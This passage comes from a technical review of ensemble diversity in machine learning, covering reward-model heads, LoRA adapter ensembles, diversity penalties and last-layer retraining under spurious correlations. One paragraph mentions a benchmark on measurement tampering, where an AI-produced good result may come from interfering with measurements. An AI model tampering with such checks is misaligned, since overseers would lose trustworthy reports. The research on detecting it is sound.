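| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Amazon (star ratings) | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst-region accuracy | 31.3% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Macro F1 | 30.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

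Results on a fifth WILDS task, Camelyon17, were more favourable to HyRe, which scored 75.2% against 71.5% for the uniform average, but accuracy varied by about five points between runs. Fine-tuning on the same labels did worse than HyRe when there were 4 or 8 examples and better when there were more.

Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the four shifts are structural rather than matters of preference, so the heads may not cover the right behaviour. They also suggest that some of the shifted data may be no more ambiguous than the training data. More varied heads could help if the right rule is missing, but no set of heads would help much if the data have little ambiguity. Reporting the best weights in hindsight, as they did for RewardBench, would help distinguish these explanations.

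HyRe's comparison table favours the explanation that the heads lacked the right rule, at least on two tasks. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network, scored 72.5% on CivilComments and 42.8% on FMoW. It had group labels that HyRe did not, and the underlying networks may have differed. Still, similar features could probably have supported heads much better than any mixture HyRe found, but the random priors did not produce them.

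The division between structure and preference is also not entirely clear. The Amazon task tests a model on reviewers it has not seen, who may use the stars differently. This is a difference between people, but a single set of weights for all the new reviewers could not adapt to each of them.

### The same heads on a frozen backbone

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tested heads with prior networks on frozen backbones and compared them with untrained heads and with *principal directions*. To find these directions, they computed the difference vector z for each of 550,000 comparisons and took the 100 orthogonal directions along which the vectors varied most. Each direction served as a linear head. The adaptation set had 5 comparisons for each of five personal qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour,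 and 15 for each part of RewardBench.

| Heads | Personal qualities, 2B | Personal qualities, 8B | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| 100 trained heads with priors | 72.1% | 83.2% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| 100 random heads, uniform weights | 84.8% | 82.3% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian weights | 77.1% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
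| 100 principal directions | 90.0% | 93.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

The trained heads with priors did about as well as a single head. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.000 over 20 different adaptation sets, so it made no difference which examples a user supplied. This would be expected if all the heads had collapsed into one function, and Luo and colleagues likewise suspect a lack of diversity. With 550,000 comparisons and only 2,048 or 4,096 features, the data probably constrained the heads in every direction, so the priors had no lasting effect. Luo and colleagues do not report the size of their priors, which may have been much smaller than HyRe's, and HyRe also trained its backbone. Their negative result is therefore the closest evidence on frozen language models, but not a direct replication of HyRe.

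It is stranger that untrained heads could do so well. Luo and colleagues weight each head by exp(−loss), using the average logistic loss. When scores are small, this weight is roughly proportional to

1 + ½ w·z̄,

where z̄ is the average difference vector in the user's examples. For orthogonal heads, the weighted sum is then the plain sum of the heads plus half the projection of z̄ onto the directions they span. In other words, the reweighting builds a new head that leans towards what the user preferred. It works even if none of the original heads was a good rule, because they only have to supply directions, as in *Project and Probe*.

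The frozen features also contained information about preferences that the trained head did not fully capture. The trained 2B head scored 50.6% on user-friendliness, about chance, while one of the principal directions scored 79.8%. On humour, the figures were 69.0% and 96.4%. Choosing the best of 100 directions on the test data inflates the directions' scores, but the differences are too large to be explained by luck alone. Other reward-model ensembles vary the pretraining seed or give each member an adapter, which changes the features as well as the heads.

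### Are the heads hypotheses?

A head's reading of human preferences is a plausible hypothesis only if it fits the training data. Lee, Williams and colleagues do not report how well each head fits, but their diversity measurements give reason to doubt that all of them do. On an average RewardBench dataset, the best and worst heads differed by 73 percentage points in accuracy. On offensive requests that the model should refuse, the gap was 100 points, so one head got every case right and another got every case wrong. Those two heads might hold different views on when to refuse, but there was also a 79-point gap on C++ programming tasks, where correctness is not a matter of taste. At least some of the heads seem to be bad reward models rather than alternative readings of human preferences.

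The training data weaken the case that the heads capture different readings of human preferences. Luo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as labelled by GPT, so HyRe's heads were not trained on the choices of people who disagreed. The heads differ mainly in how they generalize from one labeller's choices to new cases. After 20 examples, the weights were about as spread out as if 43 of the 100 heads shared them equally, which again looks more like combining many heads than finding the one correct hypothesis.

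Preference differences are still probably easier to handle than complete correlation. A pool of human comparisons usually contains some examples of each taste, while the training photographs contain no cows on sand. A pretrained language model is also likely to represent length, tone and difficulty separately, because they vary independently in ordinary text. And a blend of two tastes can suit a user whose taste lies between them, but a blend of the animal rule and the ground rule is still wrong about many cows on sand. None of this helps if length and accuracy always go together in the comparisons and the heads have all learned to favor length.

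### Explicit diversity objectives on language models

Very little work trains several heads on a language model with a diversity objective, and there seems to be no such test for reward models under complete correlation. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) trains several linear probes on a language model's internal activations and penalises similar weight vectors, but it does this to reduce false statements. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) studies abusive text on which annotators disagree, and includes a term that can either reward or penalise disagreement between ensemble members. In its experiments, the term adjusts only the number of members and how much weight each one gets, because the members are separately fine-tuned networks that stay frozen.

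The nearest example is ACE, introduced in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). It handles complete correlation in both images and text. Like DivDis and D-BAT, it uses unlabelled target data, but it trains the heads to disagree on only some of the inputs. The designer sets a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of target inputs on which the two rules differ. With a batch of 100 texts and a bound of 0.1, ACE finds the five texts most likely to get the answers 0 and 1 from the two heads, and the five most likely to get 1 and 0. It then trains the heads to give those answers more confidently, using only those ten texts from the batch.

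This removes a weakness of the older methods. Across six datasets, DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the proof by Benoit and colleagues suggests. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat both when the true rate was 0.1, and with a bound of 0.5 it beat both at rates of 0.5 and above. Setting the bound above the true rate made ACE perform worse, because the heads then had to disagree on inputs where both rules give the same answer. Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a language-model benchmark on *measurement tampering*, where the task is to tell whether a good result is real or something has interfered with the measurements. ACE was competitive with other methods even though it did not use the measurements that might be false.

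To use ACE on preferences, a designer would need pairs of answers on which the candidate rules conflict, such as a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. Heads can help to find such pairs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added 100 trainable heads, each with its own prior network, to a reward model with nine billion parameters. Training these heads does not update the backbone, though training a separate main head does. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the system selects for judgement the one pair, out of 120 possible, on which the heads' predictions differ most.

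Even before training, the heads' disagreement reflected meaningful differences between answers. When a prompt asked whether a remark was positive or negative, the heads disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." The full system needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match ordinary training with 200,000. A larger reward model, not people, supplied these judgements. Some of the gain came from updating the models continuously rather than from the heads.

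## Do low-rank adapters give more varied hypotheses than heads alone?

Heads on a frozen backbone all use the same features, and the 100 heads that Luo and colleagues trained on frozen language models behaved almost identically. Low-rank adapters give each member its own version of the features, so adapters can express rules that no head can. But adapters trained with the same recipe still tend to end up similar unless they have large random starting weights, different data or different architectures. Nearly all the experiments measure accuracy and uncertainty, which doesn't show whether any two adapters follow different rules.

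### What an adapter adds

A layer of a network multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix W. An adapter leaves W frozen and uses

W + BA

in its place. If W has k rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank r is small. A condenses h to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) adds adapters to an image network whose attention layers use 768 × 768 matrices (589,824 weights each). A rank-8 adapter for one matrix has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. The network has 48 such matrices, so each ensemble member needs 48 × 12,288 = 589,824 adapter weights, plus 76,900 for its own head if there are 100 classes. Sixteen members add about 12% to the network's 87 million parameters.

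In the worked example, suppose the last layer of the backbone receives h = (g, b), the background and the shape, and its matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0). The features are then (3g, 0), and no head can use the shape. A rank-1 adapter with A = (0, 1) and B = (0, 1)ᵀ changes the lower-right zero in the matrix to 1. The features become (3g, b), and the shape head works again. An adapter cannot restore a property that is missing from its input, but adapters in early layers receive something close to the raw image, so there are few properties they cannot restore.

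Adapters also improve features in practice. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted people's brain activity from the films they were watching. With the same kind of linear readout, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.291 on a frozen backbone and 0.326 with rank-16 adapters. The gain disappeared when they trained the adapters on recordings shifted out of step with the film.

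An older method, *BatchEnsemble*, gives each member two vectors, u and v, for each shared matrix:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (uᵢvᵢᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Each member therefore rescales the layer's inputs and outputs, at a cost of only 1,536 numbers for a 768 × 768 matrix. A zero in W stays zero, so a member could not restore the shape in the example by itself. Training can still restore it for all members at once, because BatchEnsemble also trains W.

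Adapters save memory more reliably than computation. Heads can share one pass through a frozen backbone, but each adapter changes the features and so needs its own pass. Mühlematter and colleagues' 16-member adapter ensemble needed about 2.3 gigabytes of memory to classify an image, while separate networks needed 22 gigabytes. Both took about half an hour per pass through the training data. Ying and colleagues reduced training time by processing many adapters together. On short inputs, a training step for 32 adapters took 8% longer than a step for one, because a single adapter had left much of the hardware idle.

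### Small changes to the weights

When training changes the weights only slightly, an adapted network behaves much like a linear head. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and δ the change. The score f is then

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + δ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the score responds to each weight. The term f(x; θ₀) is the same for every member. In the other term, the gradient takes the place of the feature vector φ(x), and δ takes the place of the head's weights. The limits on heads therefore return: two members with the same training scores can differ on a new input only if its gradient lies partly outside the span of the training gradients.

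This limit is much looser than the one on heads, because the gradient has hundreds of thousands of entries, while the image network has 768 features. Meaningless disagreement is therefore even easier to produce with adapters than with heads.

The formula BA adds a further twist. If a layer's input is h(x), and s(x) lists how strongly the score responds to each of the layer's outputs, the adapter changes the score by about

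s(x)ᵀ B A h(x).

Adapters usually start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained network. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out that A receives no gradient until B has moved away from zero, so early in training each member is a linear model of its own r random combinations of the layer's input. Because these combinations differ, the members can learn different rules even when the loss is convex.

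This example again uses h = (g, b), with a pretrained score of zero. Each member adds c·Ah to that score, where c = 1/1.2. One member has A = (1, 0.2) and the other has A = (0.2, 1). Both score +1 on the training input (1, 1). On the conflict input (−1, 1), the first scores −0.67 and the second scores +0.67, so one follows the background and the other follows the shape.

This variety depends on the random draw of A, and it shrinks as the rank grows. If one member's A contained both of those rows, the first gradient steps would weight them equally, and the conflict input would score zero. Early training treats two inputs as similar to the extent that h(x)ᵀAᵀA h(x′) is large. With many random rows, this approaches a multiple of the dot product h(x)·h(x′), which is the same for every member. The typical random deviation is about 35% of the vectors' size at rank 8 and 6% at rank 256, and it averages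 out further over dozens of matrices. In this approximation, a higher rank makes members more alike, although it lets each of them express more.

### Adapters on language models

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters that takes up 25 gigabytes. An adapter of rank 8 takes up 30 megabytes. They trained five adapters on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions, and 20 in one further test, then averaged the adapted models' probabilities. Averaging usually improved both accuracy and *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Each additional adapter helped less than the one before.

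The adapters were also compared with an ensemble of retrained last layers, which is close to training linear heads on a frozen backbone. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, last layers | Calibration error, adapters | Calibration error, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83% | 52% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 48% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
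| ARC, easy | 86% | 72% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC, challenge | 69% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 60% | 46% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 41% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The adapters were far more accurate, but accuracy is weak evidence of variety, which Wang and colleagues did not compare between the two ensembles. The last layers all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably ended up as near copies of one another. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the last layers underfit the data, in which case they do not count as hypotheses.

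On CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues found that either random starting weights or a random data order alone was enough for a useful ensemble, but the data order contributed more. Saxena and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they trained new heads. This is probably because new heads with random weights make different predictions before training begins, whereas adapters all start with the same predictions because B starts at zero. The adapters' random weights affect only the direction in which training moves them.

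Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, trained five rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B, each with 3,407,872 trainable parameters, or about 0.05% of the model's total. They penalised the size of the low-rank update BA, which kept the members near the pretrained weights. On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble overfitted much less than its members did, because the members became confident in different answers. On the two MMLU subjects, the ensemble was not significantly better than a single adapter.

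Small weight changes are a likelier explanation for the lack of gains with the Mistral adapters than small training sets. The Adam optimizer changes a weight by roughly one step size at most per update, so a weight could move by about 0.0025 over all the training on social sciences, compared with 0.05 in the LLaMA experiment. Wang and colleagues also found that stopping training early could remove the benefit of the ensemble. Balabanov and Linander instead blame the small MMLU training sets, which have about 400 questions each, but Wang and colleagues saw gains with nearly the same sets.

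The Mistral study also shows why disagreement is weak evidence that members have learned different rules. After training on the science and mathematics questions, the members disagreed more about new questions of that kind than about commonsense or social-science questions, which they had not trained on. They apparently disagreed because the questions were hard, which could happen even if all five relied on the same features.

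### The size of the random start

Mühlematter and colleagues reported the strongest evidence for variety among adapters. They compared their adapter ensembles with separate networks that all started from the same pretrained weights. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, pairs of adapted members disagreed on more test images than pairs of separate networks did. The accuracy gained by combining members roughly indicates how useful such differences were on each task.

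| Task | Members | Adapters, one → combined | Full networks, one → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 16 | 79.6% → 82.5% | 76.6% → 79.8% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 16 | 83.2% → 88.0% | 84.1% → 85.8% |
| ESC-50 (sounds) | 8 | 88.0% → 91.1% | 89.6% → 91.3% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 91.6% → 92.7% | 92.5% → 93.2% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 4 | 47.7% → 49.3% | 42.6% → 49.6% |

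Combining adapters gained 4.8 points on the skin lesions, compared with 1.7 for combining separate networks. On iNaturalist, adapters gained 1.6 points and separate networks gained 7.0. The starting weights may explain much of this difference. For most tasks, Mühlematter and colleagues filled A with random numbers ten times the usual size, but for iNaturalist they used the usual size. They also used a higher rank and a different optimizer for iNaturalist, so the effect of the starting weights can't be isolated.

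They tested the effect of the starting weights directly, using an ensemble of eight members on the skin lesion data. They measured diversity as one minus the average correlation between the members' weight matrices.

| Size of A at the start, relative to usual | Diversity score | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 85.4% | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 86.0% | 0.374 |
| 12 | 0.184 | 88.1% | 0.345 |
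| 40 | 0.511 | 88.2% | 0.344 |

With starting weights of the usual size, the members were almost identical by this measure. The score presumably includes the frozen weights, which all members share, so it partly measures how far the adapters have moved from them. Still, accuracy rose by nearly three points before levelling off. A likely reason is that Adam's steps are about equally large whatever the size of A, so training soon overwrites a small A with directions that all members learn, while a large A keeps its own random directions.

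Making the adapters' initial random weights too large hurts performance. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 81.5% at the usual size to 82.6% at 15 times that size, then fell to 82.2% at 30 times. Calibration error was lowest, at 0.034, at five and ten times the usual size, and rose to 0.043 at 30 times. These losses are small, but they show that too much random variety reduces accuracy, as Rubinstein and colleagues found with strong diversity penalties.

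Freezing the backbone matters too. When Mühlematter and colleagues also trained the backbone on iNaturalist, the adapter ensemble fell from 49.3% to 44.0%, barely above a single network trained the same way. They suspect that the shared weights absorbed the adapters' differences. *LoMETab* (2026) supports this with networks trained from scratch on tabular data. Members of the form W + BA quickly settled at low diversity, while members that multiplied the shared weights, as in BatchEnsemble, stayed much more diverse. Multiplying may keep members diverse when all the weights train together, but BatchEnsemble reached only 68.8% on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained image network.

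### A penalty on similar adapters

The evidence from reward models is less favourable to plain adapters. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the spread of scores among five reward adapters was a poor measure of uncertainty. They suspected that the adapters were too similar, since each learns only a small update to the same weights, so they added a term to the training loss that encourages differences between the adapters' A matrices.

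The term stacks these matrices on top of each other and computes

‖A‖* / ‖A‖F.

Training maximises the ratio of the stacked matrix's *nuclear norm* ‖A‖* to its Frobenius norm ‖A‖F. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches space in each of its main directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and dividing by it stops training from raising the ratio just by enlarging the weights.

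If two rank-1 members both have A = (1, 0), the stacked matrix has singular values √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If one has (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 2/√2, about 1.41. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is about 1.26. The ratio rises as the members' input directions become more independent.

| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
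| OPT-330M | One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT-330M | Five adapters | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT-330M | Five adapters with the term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | One fully fine-tuned model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B | Five adapters | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | Five adapters with the term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The term added one percentage point on the larger model and nothing on the smaller. Zhai and colleagues saw a clearer benefit when they trained a language model against the rewards. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly and then no longer distinguished good answers from those of an overtrained model. With the term, uncertainty rose more gradually throughout.

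One would expect a modest effect because random matrices are already nearly orthogonal. For five adapters of rank 8 on an input with 4,096 entries, the ratio starts at about 99.9% of its maximum, so the term can only stop the members from becoming more similar later. The term also ignores B, so it treats two members with the same A as identical even if their outputs are opposite. As with the gradient penalty, members can satisfy it by using different copies of one property.

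Another problem with treating these adapters as hypotheses is that each member doesn't have to fit the data. Zhai and colleagues apply the preference loss to the members' *average* reward, so one member can misjudge a comparison without increasing the loss if the others compensate. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reuses the nuclear-norm term on adapters trained by reinforcement learning, but gives each adapter its own loss.

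### What makes adapters differ

Ying and colleagues have the broadest evidence on this question, from 261 adapted models. Changing the seed, the rank, the layer that the readout used or the subset of training data added little variety to the models' errors. Changing the backbone or the type of readout added much more. If every member's errors have variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of an average of n members is

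σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With ρ = 0.9, five members reduce the variance to 92% of its original value, and no number of members can reduce it below 90%. Adding more adapters from the same recipe therefore soon stops helping. On the brain data, fifteen well-chosen models scored 0.3465, almost as much as all 261, which scored 0.3483.

Results differ on whether a higher rank makes the members more diverse. *POETS* (2026), which puts several adapters on the last layer of a language model, found that raising the rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased diversity. Mühlematter and colleagues advise against very high ranks because they tend to reduce diversity, as the linear approximation also suggests. In *POETS*, each member is trained with its own random weights on the training examples, and a higher rank may let members respond more fully to those differences. Without the random weights, the members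 were less diverse.

Data augmentation can also make adapters more diverse. *ST-LoRA* (2026) collects several adapters from a single training run to label farmland images. Without augmentation, they were less diverse on every measure than an ensemble trained without the low-rank restriction. Augmenting the images made both ensembles more diverse and left little difference between them. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), the five adapters differ in rank, learning rate, training sample and the matrices they change. The findings on brain data suggest that the ranks and samples may contribute little, but Ying and colleagues do not isolate the effect of the choice of matrices.

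None of these comparisons sets an intended feature against a spurious one. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) does test adapters on Waterbirds, but apparently trains only one at a time. No published study seems to train several adapters to disagree on target data, though the DivDis loss would work for adapters unchanged.

As with D-BAT, the members might simply change their answers on target images. A low rank might limit this, and the rank is easy to vary. At rank 0, the members are heads on a frozen backbone, and at full rank they are nearly separate networks that start from the same pretrained weights. The proposed Waterbirds test compares separate, shared and frozen backbones. Adding adapters of several ranks would show how freely a member must be able to change the features before it learns to recognise the bird.

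## Do pretrained features already contain the intended rule?

Heads on a frozen backbone can learn the intended rule only if the backbone already computes the features that rule needs. A bird classifier that relies on the background may still have good features for the bird but give them too little weight. To test this, researchers keep the features and train a new head on labelled images in which bird and background vary independently. On the standard image tests, the new head recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the features for the intended rule were usually there. However, the new head is trained on labels that identify the intended rule, while heads that are only required to disagree with each other are trained without such labels.

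### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced this procedure as deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). After ordinary training on the task, they fit the new head by logistic regression on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. Assembling that set requires knowing the background of each image as well as the type of bird.

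Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds head on about 500 images, using 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. With so many more features than images, Cover's count implies that a linear head can fit practically any labelling, so only its accuracy on new images is informative. They also penalised the absolute size of the head's weights, which sets many of them to zero. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with this penalty and 87.7% without it.

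They also used three other tasks. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, mentions of religion, race or gender are correlated with toxic comments.

| Task | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
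|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight the groups as in the training data, where the spurious feature usually gives the right answer.

*Group DRO*, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the group where it does worst, scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted new heads to both ordinary and group DRO networks. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network stayed at about 90%. Group DRO therefore seems to have learned a better head, but much the same features as ordinary training.

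The case is harder when the correlation is complete. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the 240 conflicting images from Waterbirds before training the backbone on it. The original head scored 31.9% in the worst group, and a new one scored 89.9%. The new head was trained on some conflicting images, but only a few, because each fit used 224 images, with 56 from each of the four groups to match the smallest. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the same method did worse than DivDis, perhaps because their ordinary network had poorer features.

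In a second test, which needed no new head, Kirichenko and colleagues pasted the test birds onto plain grey backgrounds. A network trained under complete correlation scored 38.4% in the worst group on the usual pictures and 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained only on grey pictures. The score it gave a whole picture was also close to the sum of the scores it gave the bird alone and the background alone. The network did use the bird, but the background outweighed it when the two conflicted, as with the least-norm head (0.3, 0.1) in the worked example.

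### What pretraining contributes

All these image networks started from ImageNet weights. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two stages of training, fitting a new head each time.

| How the backbone learned its features | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The task only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

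On Waterbirds, nearly all the features the head needed came from ImageNet pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that its training set, with fewer than 5,000 images, is too small to learn good bird features from scratch. On CelebA, training on the task contributed more. The last row applies to a strictly frozen backbone, which lowers the CelebA score by 15 points even before diversity is considered.

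Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test with many backbones. One was ConvNext Large, a newer image network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose labels include many of the Waterbirds species. With a new head, it scored 94.0% when the backbone had not been trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when it had. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns good features. The same caution applies to diversity objectives. If pretraining has already supplied a bird feature, success on Waterbirds shows that heads can pick out a feature learned from ImageNet's labels, but it gives little evidence about features that nobody labelled.

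On the other three image tasks (CelebA, satellite photographs and chest X-rays), training on the task improved the features of every backbone tested. A stronger backbone narrowed the gap between frozen and task-trained features on CelebA, where the best frozen backbone reached 88.3% and the best one trained on the task reached 92.2%.

### Where a new head is not enough

Kirichenko and colleagues report the clearest failure themselves. They stacked two small pictures in each image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below, which was either a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top digit was completely correlated with the lower picture's class, networks trained from random weights used only the top digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A new head could classify the lower digit and the garment well, but not the vehicle. When 1% of the training images broke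 the correlation, a new head could classify all three with high accuracy.

A successful probe does not prove that training built the feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits only and then fitted new heads for the lower pictures. These heads scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on garments and 61.4% on vehicles. On garments and vehicles, they did about as well as heads fitted to networks trained on both pictures under complete correlation. The garment feature was probably a by-product of learning strokes and edges. Such by-products are just as usable for training heads, but they seem not to be enough when the intended feature is complex.

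Yunis found a similar result with digits and vehicles side by side, in the series of networks that each had to avoid the main directions of the networks before it. A linear probe on the middle layers of five early networks in the series told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Yunis suspects that even this figure is inflated because the probe was so large. For five late networks, accuracy was 69.3%, but results varied too much between runs to be sure that the two groups differed.

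Pretraining on ImageNet does not always supply the features a new head needs. Image networks tend to rely on texture more than shape. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ImageNet network chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head on pictures with the original texture removed, and the share rose to 34.0%. Training the entire network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Reaching that figure required changing the features, which a new head cannot do, though an adapter might.

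### Features that one training run drops

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why a feature may go missing. They judge a set of features Φ by the lowest loss that a linear head on it can reach,

C(Φ) = min over w of E[ ℓ(w·Φ(x), y) ],

where E is the average over some distribution of data. A further feature contains new information if adding it lowers C.

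In the worked example, background and shape always agree during training, so a head that uses only the background can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and adding the shape can't reduce it any further. On balanced data, a head that uses only the background can't get below log 2, about 0.69, while a head that also uses the shape can approach zero. The training loss doesn't reflect this benefit, so training may never build the shape feature, or may build it and then lose it.

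Weight decay speeds up the loss of features. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear head on its features for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. Izmailov and colleagues saw smaller and less consistent effects, perhaps because their networks were pretrained and only had to keep features that already existed.

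If different runs keep different features, joining their feature vectors should help on new tasks. Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds and fitted one linear head to the joined features.

| Backbone | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
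| Four joined, then trained as one | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The wide network has as many features as the four joined networks, so the number of features does not explain the gain. The architecture does not explain it either, because the same four networks did worse when they were trained as one. In that case, one of the four accounted for nearly all of the performance, and the networks' individual accuracies differed by up to 73 points.

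In another experiment, they saved five snapshots during one run with a large step size and joined them. On tasks with only a few labelled examples, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separate runs, and much better than the best single snapshot. The network had evidently learned useful features during the run and then lost them.

This result is compatible with the success of last-layer retraining because the networks differed in their earlier training. Distinguishing ImageNet's thousand labels requires features for animals and probably for scenery too. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds does not encourage the network to keep the bird features, but it is too brief to destroy them. The vehicle networks had no earlier training stage that required features for cars and trucks.

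Joining features also makes the result depend less on the random seed. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, a single network averaged 66.6% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, while twenty joined networks averaged 76.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. But joining cannot add a feature that no run learned, and every run is biased toward simple features in the same way.

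In 2026, Yunis repeated the comparison with smaller networks, training them on ten ImageNet classes and testing their features on CIFAR-100 with a linear probe. One wide network scored 25.1%, and the joined features of ten networks scored 29.8%. The joined features scored 35.7% when each new network was also trained to make its middle-layer features dissimilar to those of an earlier network. So on images, training networks to differ can improve the joined features more than using different random seeds alone.

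The language experiment in the same thesis is less conclusive. Yunis trained six small language models on simple stories and compared their averaged predictions with those of one model three times as wide, which took a similar amount of computation. The six did better on Simple English Wikipedia but slightly worse on stories. Averaging cancels random errors even if all the models use the same features, so this is weaker evidence than a linear probe on joined features. The six also predicted Wikipedia very poorly, with a loss of 7.68, which is equivalent to guessing among roughly 2,200 equally likely tokens. Requiring dissimilar features did not help here. It made the features less alike, but the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar as before, which suggests that the models had rearranged the same information.

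### How easily a feature can be read

Features can be more or less readable. In the worked example, a head could read the shape only with very large weights. Features also differ in how much data and training it takes to use them, and this seems to predict which one a network will adopt.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, an early pretrained language model. After fine-tuning, BERT takes "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's features with more than 90% accuracy.

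They measure the *extractability* of a feature by its *minimum description length*. Imagine sending someone the feature's yes-or-no labels for a list of sentences the receiver already has. The labels go out in blocks. After each block, both sides train a classifier on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next one. The total cost in bits is

MDL = n₁ + Σ −log₂ pᵢ(y | x),

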